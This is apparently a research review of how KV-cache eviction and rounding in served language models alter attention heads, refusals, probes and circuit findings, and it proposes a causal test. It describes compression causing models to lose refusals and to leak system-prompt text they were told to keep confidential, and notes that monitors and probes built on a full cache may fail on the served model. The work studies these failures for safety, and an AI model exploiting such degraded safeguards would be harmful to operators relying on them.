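In eight of the nine models studied most closely, rounding only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage. Errors in the keys change only the attention weights, so most lost refusals probably begin with heads attending to the wrong tokens, or to the right tokens in the wrong proportions. The experiments don't identify those heads because they rounded the cache at least one whole layer at a time.

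The problem also appeared in vLLM, a production engine, where Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.1% of its refusals with one FP8 cache variant and 30.3% with a less precise one. Unlike eviction with a fixed budget, rounding can affect even short requests like these.

### Instructions that drop out of a prompt

Eviction can also make a model ignore one instruction while it still follows others. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, using Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with five policies: StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and K-Norm. TOVA keeps the tokens with the highest current attention weights, while K-Norm ignores attention and ranks entries by the length of their key vectors. The test used 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as which language to answer in. As compression increased, the models failed on some kinds of instruction much sooner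 than on others. They also began to fail earlier on prompts with several instructions than on prompts with one.

The most serious case involved a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that come before a user's message. Chen and colleagues put a confidentiality instruction first, telling the model not to disclose its instructions, and a task instruction after it. They compressed the system prompt before the user's message arrived, then tested separately whether the model carried out the task and whether it disclosed the task instruction when a user asked for it.

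Under most policies, the models kept following the task instruction even at high compression. They stopped following the confidentiality instruction at much lower compression, and at moderate ratios they often repeated text they were supposed to withhold. At the highest ratios, leakage fell again because the models no longer had enough of the text to repeat. A low leakage rate can therefore mean either that the confidentiality instruction works or that the model has lost the secret.

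The cause was that the policies that preserved the task kept most of its entries and deleted more of the confidentiality instruction. The difference was largest under StreamingLLM and SnapKV. For example, suppose the confidentiality instruction has 70 tokens, the task instruction after it has 50, and the server deletes half of the 120 entries. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 56, so all 50 task tokens survive but only 10 of the 70 confidentiality tokens do. SnapKV's bias probably has a related cause, since it scores entries by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt, where the task instruction was. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the instructions, the model became worse at following the task.

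They propose two remedies. Fair eviction gives each instruction a share of the budget in proportion to its length. If two instructions have $n_X$ and $n_Y$ tokens and keep $b_X$ and $b_Y$ of them, the rule is

$$\frac{b_X}{n_X} = \frac{b_Y}{n_Y},$$

which in the example keeps 35 confidentiality tokens and 25 task tokens. The other remedy is a whitelist: a person marks the crucial words, and the policy must keep them within the same total budget.

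Chen and colleagues scored each remedy by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the drop in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B, with 40% to 70% of entries deleted, fair eviction raised the score by 0.22 under StreamingLLM, 0.05 under SnapKV and less than 0.01 under H2O. Whitelisting gained about as much on Llama, and on Qwen it raised the score more than fair eviction did under SnapKV and H2O. Deleting equal shares of both instructions isn't enough on its own, since K-Norm already came close to doing so and still leaked because it kept the wrong tokens within each one. Both remedies require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends.

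A head that attends to the confidentiality instruction in a research run might work just as well in the served model but have no instruction left to attend to. The leak is evidence that the instruction has lost its influence, but it doesn't identify which heads carried that influence, because the policies deleted cache entries across all heads and layers.

### Hallucination when every head loses the answer

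Ananthanarayanan and colleagues tried to link wrong answers to the information still available to the attention heads. They tested two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on seven sets of invented texts. The tasks included recalling facts from short biographies, telling similar people apart, following chains of linked facts, and answering "I don't know" when a question used the wrong pronoun for a person. The eviction policies ranked cache entries by how much attention they were likely to receive from later queries and deleted 10% to 90% of them, usually before the model received the question.

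The main measure is the global eviction ratio, the share of answer tokens that every head has lost:

$$\text{GER} = \frac{\text{answer tokens that no head kept}}{\text{all answer tokens}}.$$

If an answer has five tokens and two of them are missing from every head, the ratio is 0.4, even if each of the other three survives in only one head.

On direct recall of the biographies, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed above 90 out of 100 until the policies had deleted about 40% of the cache. Scores on chains of facts fell faster, but Llama-3-8B scored only 31.5 on them with a full cache, so they are a poor test of compression's effect. At about 90% deletion, hallucinations rose sharply in all five models, as did the global eviction ratio.

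The paper describes this as a phase transition, in which the model keeps working while at least one route to the answer survives and fails abruptly when none is left. This fits the data, but the highest deletion level tested was 90%, so the experiments can't show whether there is a threshold there or a steep rise that continues beyond it. Both measures also rise as the policies delete more, so they would correlate even if one didn't cause the other. Comparing answers with high and low ratios at the same deletion level would be a stronger test.

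Some answers were wrong even though the ratio was low. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute these failures to rigidity: too many heads attend to the same tokens and can't switch to others when those disappear. They measure this in each layer by finding the token each head attends to most, counting the different tokens, and dividing by the number of heads. If six of eight heads attend most to the first token and the other two each choose a different one, the result is 3/8. A lower result means stronger agreement. In the Llama models, heads agreed more in early layers than in later ones, while the Qwen models showed the opposite.

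The definition doesn't exclude sink tokens, so strong agreement may only mean that many heads are idle. A simpler explanation for wrong answers at a low global eviction ratio is that the ratio counts a fact as fully available if one head keeps it, but a single head was rarely enough in the planted-fact experiment by Wang and colleagues.

Another drop in scores may have been wrongly attributed to compression. On the pronoun task, Llama-3-8B scored 75.6 when the questions came after the text and 60.9 when they came before it, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.9 to 52.0. The paper suggests that the models became too ready to answer because cache entries were chosen with the questions in view. But its table lists these as scores with nothing deleted. If that's right, the drop came from the way the prompt presented the questions.

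### Probes trained after compression

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to predict the type of the correct answer, such as a person, place or organisation. For several types, probe scores began to fall at moderate compression, while the models' answers remained accurate. Near 90% deletion, some probes still scored well although the model was hallucinating.

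These results are evidence that internal states can change before accuracy does. They also suggest that a model may hold information without using it, but the evidence for this is weaker, because a probe can predict "person" even when the internal states contain no information about which person, and a question beginning with "who" may reveal the answer's type.

The probes don't test whether a finding from a research run transfers to a compressed cache, because Ananthanarayanan and colleagues trained a new probe at each compression level, using internal states from the model running with that compression. Someone monitoring a served model would more likely train a probe once, with a full cache, and then leave it unchanged. If compression moves the information about the answer into a different direction of the internal state, a new probe would learn that direction and score well, but the old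 one would fail because it still reads the original direction.

The retrained scores still set a rough upper limit on the score of an older probe of the same kind, which is unlikely to do better than a probe trained on the compressed states. Even when the new probe does well, the old one could score anywhere from chance to the same level.

### Deleting entries at random

Wang and colleagues found that on long reasoning tasks, deleting cache entries by attention often doesn't work much better than deleting them at random. It should work much better if attention identified the entries that a model needs. Their policy, Random Attention, keeps the whole prompt and deletes generated tokens at random, separately for each key-value head. They compared it with SnapKV, R-KV, TriAttention and VaSE, which favours entries whose values cover a wide range.

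On three models and five sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, random deletion did significantly better in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one. On a fourth model, other methods did significantly better than random deletion in three cases. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, and its last column compares these methods on the passcode that the text states only once.

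| Cache | Math500 | AIME 2025 and 2026 | Passcode recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.9% | 64.2% | – |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 41.8% | 0.4% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 49.4% | 83.6% |
| TriAttention | 86.4% | 59.2% | 1.6% |
| Random Attention | 87.4% | 61.0% | 0% |

Random deletion still lowered the Math500 score by 6.5 points, but SnapKV lowered it by over three times as much, mainly because it deleted the question. In the runs that Wang and colleagues logged, only 32% to 42% of the prompt's tokens remained in at least one head under SnapKV. SnapKV's score rose from 70.3% to 82.9% when they made it keep the whole prompt, and random deletion's score fell from 87.4% to 45.9% when they let it remove prompt tokens too.

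Compression studies on reasoning therefore need a random baseline that protects the same tokens as the method being tested. Without one, a method can appear to select the right reasoning steps when its advantage comes from keeping the question. This finding also limits what reasoning scores can show about retrieval heads, because a head that loses one copy of an intermediate result can often read a later restatement of it.

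The ranking changes on the passcode test, which removes that backup. With TriAttention or random deletion, the two best methods on mathematics, the model almost never recalled the passcode. With R-KV, which did worse than either on both mathematics tests, the model recalled it 84% of the time, probably because R-KV favours keys unlike the others in the cache. A model can therefore keep most of its mathematics score while losing the ability to recall a fact stated once.

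The models also wrote more when their caches were compressed. On Math500, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 5,300 tokens with a full cache, 7,100 with random deletion and 14,200 with SnapKV. Some of the extra text may be the model working out again what it had lost. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and an accuracy score would not show it.

In another experiment, they divided a planted fact among Qwen3-4B's key-value heads so that no head held two neighbouring tokens. The model still retrieved the fact 33% of the time, compared with 39% when the same amount of the fact survived as an intact sentence. No single head could have copied the whole fact, so different heads probably supplied different tokens. A finding that one head copies the whole fact would be wrong for this cache, even though the model's answers changed little.

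### What right and wrong answers can establish

A model's accuracy can stay the same under compression even if many of its answers change. If it solves 400 of 500 problems with either the full or the compressed cache, up to 100 problems could have gone from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Reporting the changes in each direction would show this. It wouldn't show whether the model reached an unchanged answer by a different mechanism, since it may have used a restated copy of the fact, a different head or knowledge from its training.

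A test can rule out some of these alternatives by asking for a random number that the text states only once. The model can't know the number from training or read it from a second statement, so a correct answer shows that some route from the original statement to the output survived. That route may still run through a different head, or through a later token whose cache entry encoded the number before the server deleted the original entry.

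Wrong answers are just as hard to trace to a head. If a Qwen2-family reasoning model fails a needle test with an FP8 cache, retrieval heads in later layers may have failed because errors in the first layer gave them the wrong queries and keys. Zhang's repair changed only the first layer's cache, so these heads could recover without any change to the precision of their own cache entries.

The other failures have equally indirect causes. Models using SnapKV failed mathematics problems largely because it deleted parts of the question, and the system prompt leaked because a cache policy removed the instruction to keep it secret. In both cases the heads may have functioned normally on the entries that remained. To attribute a failure to a particular head, one would have to restore that head's cache entries or output, leave everything else compressed, and check whether the model answers correctly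 again.

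## Causal tests repeated on altered models

The most direct test of a head-level finding would be to take a circuit mapped with a full cache and repeat the same knockouts or patching with the served model's cache. A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that does this for induction heads, retrieval heads, heads linked to refusals and other safety behaviour, or the circuit for indirect object identification (completing "John gave a mango to" with the right name). Venkatesh writes that reliable oversight requires both identifying a circuit and verifying that it stays stable in deployment, but the knockouts in that paper compare model families rather than caches.

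### Changing the cache and leaving the weights alone

The closest published experiment is the planted-fact test by Wang and colleagues. They ran random eviction on Qwen3-4B but chose which key-value heads kept a fact planted 1,536 tokens before the question. The cache went through 15 rounds of eviction between the fact and the question. The test is causal because they changed what chosen heads could read and then checked the answer.

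Single heads almost never produced the right answer, so Wang and colleagues also used a graded measure. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct value,

$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{chosen heads}} - \log p_{\text{no head}}}{\log p_{\text{all heads}} - \log p_{\text{no head}}}.$$

$R$ is 0 if every head has lost the fact and 1 if every head has kept it. When an answer needed two facts and a different head held each one, $R$ was 0.31. Keeping only one of the facts gave 0.10 or 0.16.

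The experiment still does not fully repeat a circuit test. Qwen3-4B has eight key-value heads in every layer, but the experiment divides the whole model into eight "heads", so each one is apparently the same slot in all layers. Heads that share a slot number may have different functions. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare these slots with a full-cache map of the model's retrieval heads, so the results can't show whether the same heads matter before and after eviction.

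For rounding, the nearest evidence is Xu and colleagues' study of lost refusals. Their code rounds each key and value, restores it to 16 bits and passes it to attention, without changing the weights. Research on full-precision models had found that a direction in the model's internal state controls refusal, so they also measured how far the rounding errors point along it. At the most sensitive layer, the errors pointed 8.2 times more strongly along that direction in a model that finer rounding helped little than in one it helped a lot. This measurement connects the errors to a known mechanism, but it doesn't repeat the causal test of whether adding or removing the direction still switches refusals on and off with a rounded cache.

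Their layer experiments also suggest that testing parts one at a time can be misleading. In Mistral-7B, rounding the most sensitive layer to three bits removed 34.2% of refusals, while rounding the first four layers together removed 81.6%. A head that seems unaffected when only its own cache changes may behave differently when the caches in earlier layers change too.

### Chunked compression in DeepSeek-V4

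Researchers have run head knockouts on models that learned to compress their cache in training. *Periodic Weak Spots* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies chunked compression, in which a model groups consecutive tokens into windows and stores a summary of each window. DeepSeek-V4 starts a new window every four tokens in some layers and compresses far more heavily in others. It keeps exact entries only for nearby tokens.

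To summarise a window of $W$ tokens, the small models in the study compute

$$\hat{k} = \sum_{i=0}^{W-1} g_i\, C_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the internal state at the window's $i$-th token, $C_i$ is a learned matrix, and the gate weights $g_i$ add up to one. The summary value has its own matrices and weights. The model must set the weights before it knows which token a later question will concern.

Compression windows start at regular intervals, so every token has a phase, meaning its position relative to the start of a window. Zhu and colleagues found that phase can determine what the model writes. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base complete a line of its own inference code, in which "FP" should continue with "8". They placed a decorative comment above the code and varied only its length. The model preferred "8" at half of the 16 lengths and the wrong answer, "32", at the other half. The preference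 repeated every four tokens, the same interval at which compression windows start.

In a larger test, models had to give the value of one key near the middle of a 128K-token prompt containing about 16,000 key-value pairs. These are pairs of words in the text, such as a label and a code, not the cache's vectors. Accuracy differed by up to 40.2 percentage points between phases in the base models. Further training into assistants narrowed the gaps, but they remained large in DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose windows start every two tokens, had the smallest gap.

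DeepSeek-V4 differs from ordinary transformers in many ways, so Zhu and colleagues also trained small models based on Qwen3-0.6B, with and without compression. The accuracy gap between phases was at most 6.1 points with full attention but reached 78 points with compression. Averaging across phases can hide this gap almost completely. One compressed model with eight-token windows nearly matched its full-attention counterpart in average accuracy, but at its worst phase it scored 9.9%, compared with 58.4% for the counterpart.

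Pairs that straddle two windows, with the key in one and the value in the next, don't fully explain the variation in accuracy. In the main eight-token model they occur in only one phase, and accuracy varied by more than 50 points among the other seven.

### Heads that serve only some positions

Zhu and colleagues then knocked out one key-value head at a time, using mean ablation at the last position of the prompt. In the full-attention model, a knockout that hurt retrieval hurt it about equally wherever the fact was. In the compressed model, some heads mattered only for facts at a few phases, and these phases differed from head to head.

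DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base has one key-value head per layer, so the researchers replaced a layer's entire attention output. The most important layers mattered at every phase, though to different degrees, and a few earlier layers mattered only at some phases. The pattern again repeated every four tokens. The heavily compressed layers contributed little.

The gate weights explain part of this. In the main eight-token model, three layers had learned fixed weights that favored the early, middle and late parts of a window. Each gave the most weight to one token's key and to the next token's value, which suits a fact stored as a key followed by its value. Knocking out these heads did the most damage at the phases they favored. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the gate settings by one to three positions in five models, the accuracy pattern within the window largely shifted too. This is good causal evidence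 that the gates contribute to the pattern, but they can't fully explain it, because models that averaged each window also had weak phases.

They also prove that, in an idealised induction task, a head that must compress a window before the query arrives does best by putting all its weight on one key and the following value, because a blend of several tokens matches a later query less well. Gradient training on this task then settles on the same position in every window, and two heads may settle on the same position.

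DeepSeek trained V4 with the windows in place, so research runs have them too, and these results do not test compression added at serving time. When an operator compresses the cache of an ordinary model, its heads have had no chance to learn to divide up a window during training. There is therefore no reason to expect the same division of labour in Llama with SnapKV.

The lesson about averages still applies. Suppose knocking out a head lowers accuracy by 40 points at two of eight phases and has no effect at the other six. Averaged over positions, the loss is 10 points, and the head looks mildly useful everywhere. Some serving-time methods, such as KIVI and Quest, also group tokens by position, so adding a few words at the top of a prompt changes which tokens share a group. It is an open question whether this also creates weak spots, but checking would take little work.

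### Patching models with rounded weights

Researchers have repeated causal tests on models whose weights were rounded to save memory and computation. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits with versions whose weights were rounded to four or two bits, using short prompts that ask for a fact. At four bits, the right answer usually stayed among the model's top few candidates even when it no longer came first, but at two bits it fell to a rank in the thousands.

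They selected prompts that the 16-bit model answered correctly and the four-bit model got wrong, then ran two tests:

1. *Repair.* They copied an internal state from the 16-bit run into the rounded model at the same layer and token. In the four-bit model, states from early layers at the last word of the subject restored much of the right answer's probability. In the two-bit model, repairs there did almost nothing.
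2. *Zero ablation.* They ablated one state at a time. The four-bit model depended on the same layers and tokens as the original, only less strongly. In the two-bit model the dependence was diffuse, with no recognisable critical sites.

Four-bit errors therefore seem to weaken the mechanism but leave it in place, while two-bit errors destroy it. If cache rounding works the same way, a finding about an attention head could still hold under mild rounding, even on prompts where the model's answer changes.

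The comparison is limited because the tests change the whole state at a token and don't separate the heads. The same number of bits also affects a cache differently than it affects weights. Two-bit weights ruined this model, whereas KIVI's two-bit cache did Llama-2-13B little harm. Rounding the weights alters every computation at every token, while rounding the cache alters only what heads read from it. The repair method transfers well to a cache and is simpler there, because both runs use the same weights.

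### Features that change while perplexity doesn't

Many safety monitors would read features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied one existing autoencoder to the same text before and after rounding the model's weights, then correlated each feature's activity in the two runs. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

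| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At seven bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, although nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. At six bits, about half had changed noticeably, and features with low peak activity were the most fragile. Of the quarter with the lowest peaks, 5% survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

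These figures may sound worse than they are. A feature with a correlation of 0.85 counts as a loss here, but a monitor with a sensible threshold might perform almost the same. In earlier pruning work that Duan cites, a feature's survival did not necessarily predict how much it mattered to the output. Duan also used the simplest way to round weights, which better methods improve on.

The same design can be used to study a changed cache, although the percentages don't transfer. One could keep the weights and the autoencoder fixed, change only the cache, and measure which features change. This would also show whether a monitor built with a full cache still reads the right signal, which the retrained probes in the previous section couldn't show.

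Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They rounded the weights of several models to eight and four bits and found no drastic change in the models' confidence or in the number of neurons that stay near zero on all inputs. However, a similar number of near-zero neurons doesn't mean they are the same neurons. In Mistral-7B, the number of neurons with a strong influence on the answer did fall, from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at four, with almost all of the drop in the first of the three layers they examined.

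### Distilled and simplified models

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with its six-layer student DistilGPT-2 on two well-studied circuits. On indirect object identification, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between two names. The student tended to choose the person giving the object. On a task that requires a later year ("lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17…"), accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%. A head in the student's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern as the teacher's comparison head in layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945.

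Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student moving the mechanism to an earlier layer. But the student's head may have come from the teacher's, since the student's layers began as copies of teacher layers and the two heads have the same number within their layers. The student also lacks the layers that contain 19 of the 24 heads in the original circuit, which helps explain the collapse on names.

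This is the weakest analogy to a served cache. Eviction removes no layers and trains nothing, so it can't create a mechanism in a new place, although an existing backup head can take over. The comparison is still useful because the same compression ruined one circuit and left the other mostly intact. A successful test of induction heads under SnapKV would therefore be little evidence about heads involved in refusal.

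An older experiment is closer in one respect, because it simplified the keys and queries in a trained model without changing its weights. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers to match brackets, then reduced the second layer's keys and queries to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns like those in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original, but on new patterns it often failed where the original succeeded. Bracket matching in a two-layer model is much simpler than what a served chatbot does, but the result is a reason to test a compressed cache on unfamiliar prompts as well as the kind used to tune it.

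### A workable test

All the pieces of the missing experiment exist, and one research group could put them together for an open-weight model.

1. **Record what the server does.** Note the engine version, the GPU, the cache precision in each layer and the eviction policy. For each request, log which positions every key-value head keeps and when it drops the others.

2. **Reproduce the cache in research code.** For eviction, let $m_{t,j}$ be 1 if the head still has token $j$ at step $t$ and 0 if not. The weights become

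$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{m_{t,j}\, e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{j' \le t} m_{t,j'}\, e^{s_{t,j'}}}.$$

One masked pass over the finished text then reproduces the whole answer, because each token's keys and values come from masked attention in the layers below. Hwang and colleagues use such passes to measure how eviction shifts a model's predictions. To reproduce rounding, the code can round keys and values and then restore them, as Xu and colleagues do.

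The mask must start at the same point as the server's eviction. Under SnapKV, that is after prefill. *AnchorKV* (2026) builds on a method that passes only some of the prompt's tokens to the upper layers, so its mask must start during prefill. StreamingLLM also needs new position numbers at each step, which a mask alone can't supply. Before going further, the researcher should check that the reproduction gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the server.

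3. **Compare the runs on the same tokens.** Feed both versions identical text, with prompts long enough to exceed the budget. Measure the head's attention, then knock it out in each version. If $y$ is the log-probability of the right answer and $y^{-h}$ is the same quantity with head $h$ knocked out, the change in the head's effect is

$$\Delta_h = \left(y_{\text{served}} - y_{\text{served}}^{-h}\right) - \left(y_{\text{full}} - y_{\text{full}}^{-h}\right).$$

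In the first section's example of a lost backup head, $\Delta_h$ would be 7, although the head under test has not changed. The effect is easier to interpret next to the answers:

| Effect of the knockout in the served version | Answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Unchanged | The finding holds for these prompts |
| Larger | Unchanged | The head still works, but its backups have lost their entries |
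| Smaller | Unchanged | Another head or a later copy of the fact supplies the answer |
| Smaller | Worse | The head has lost the entry it needs, or errors in lower layers give it the wrong query |

Restoring the deleted entries for that head alone, while leaving everything else compressed, separates the two causes in the last row. In research code this works even for a single query head in a group.

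4. **Let both versions write freely.** A knockout can change what the policy keeps, because it alters the queries in higher layers and the text that follows. Step 3 holds the kept positions fixed and so misses this. Free generation includes it, and it also includes the shifts in attention that Ranjan recorded in most heads over the course of an answer. A random number stated once in the prompt makes the answers easy to score.

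5. **Add controls.** Repeat everything with random deletion at the same budget, and knock out random heads from the same layers. The random policy must protect the same tokens as the real one. If $\Delta_h$ is as large under random deletion as under SnapKV, the small budget is to blame and SnapKV's choice of tokens isn't. Shifting each prompt by a few tokens would catch weak spots like those in DeepSeek-V4.

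The type of ablation can matter as much as the cache. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that switching between zero, mean and other replacements can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Mean ablation also requires choosing which average to use, because compression may change a head's average output. Using the full-cache average for both the full-cache and compressed models would mix that change into the measured effect, so it's safer to compute a separate average for each and to report zero ablation as well.

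Step 3 takes a moderate amount of compute, about 60,000 passes for 20 heads from the finding, 20 random heads, 500 prompts and three caches (full, served and random). Covering all 1,024 query heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 1.5 million. Seth and colleagues' toolkit includes edge attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. It works with a fixed mask, but rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the code would have to ignore the rounding when it computes gradients. The estimates are approximate in both cases, so the heads ranked highest still need real knockouts.

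Five hundred prompts may also be too few for free generation, where $\Delta_h$ combines four success rates. If each rate is near 50% and they vary independently, the standard error of $\Delta_h$ is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25/500}$, or about 4.5 points, so a change of less than about 9 points could be due to chance. Using the same prompts in all four conditions should reduce the noise, and so should using log-probabilities in step 3.

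### Studying the served configuration directly

Interpretability researchers could avoid having to transfer findings by switching on the served cache from the start and mapping circuits with it in place.

Repeating causal tests on the altered model is good advice when the cache setting is fixed. An FP8 cache applies the same rule to every request, and DuoAttention's list of heads doesn't change between requests, so one study can cover each setting. The tests needn't take much compute. Xu and colleagues' procedure for finding the layers where rounding may disrupt refusals takes about 35 GPU-minutes per model. A full circuit study would take longer, but about as long as it would with a full cache.

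Causal tests are harder to repeat when eviction varies between requests. Under SnapKV, the cache entries a head keeps depend on the question and on when it arrives. With random eviction, even two identical requests can leave different entries. A finding then has to describe a range of caches rather than a single served model, for example "this head copies the fact in 80% of requests of this kind". Researchers would have to sample real requests, which outsiders can rarely access.

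Fast attention kernels never store the attention weights, but they return each head's output, which is enough for a knockout or a patch. Only the comparison of attention patterns requires the weights, and a researcher can recompute those offline from saved queries and keys, as Kang and Yoo did. Recomputing them on a live server would slow down every user's requests. In Wang and colleagues' test with 128 simultaneous requests, the server compressed about two requests per decoding step, and the whole batch waited each time. On Qwen3-14B, TriAttention's scoring added about 15 milliseconds to each wait and 910 seconds to the run.

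Logging what the server deletes takes much less storage than saving the cache. Llama-3.1-8B has 256 key-value heads, so the cache for a 32K-token request has about 8.4 million entries. Each entry can be deleted only once, so if the server evicts every 128 tokens, one byte per entry is enough to record the round in which it was deleted. The log would take 8 MiB, compared with 4 GiB for the cache. For random eviction, logging the random number generator's seed would be enough.

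When a causal test runs at the low precision used in serving, a knockout that appears to do nothing may have had an effect too small for the format to represent. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an automated circuit search on GPT-2 with all weights and internal states rounded to eight bits, and the search became much worse at finding the known circuit for indirect object identification. Many single connections have small effects, and rounding turned these into zeros or lost them when the model added them to larger numbers. Keeping the part under test at 32 bits largely solved the problem. An 8-bit cache alone poses less of this risk because the residual stream stays at higher precision.

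A map made on the served configuration can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Anyone who mapped the retrieval heads before the repair to FP8 attention on Hopper GPUs would have had to redo the map.
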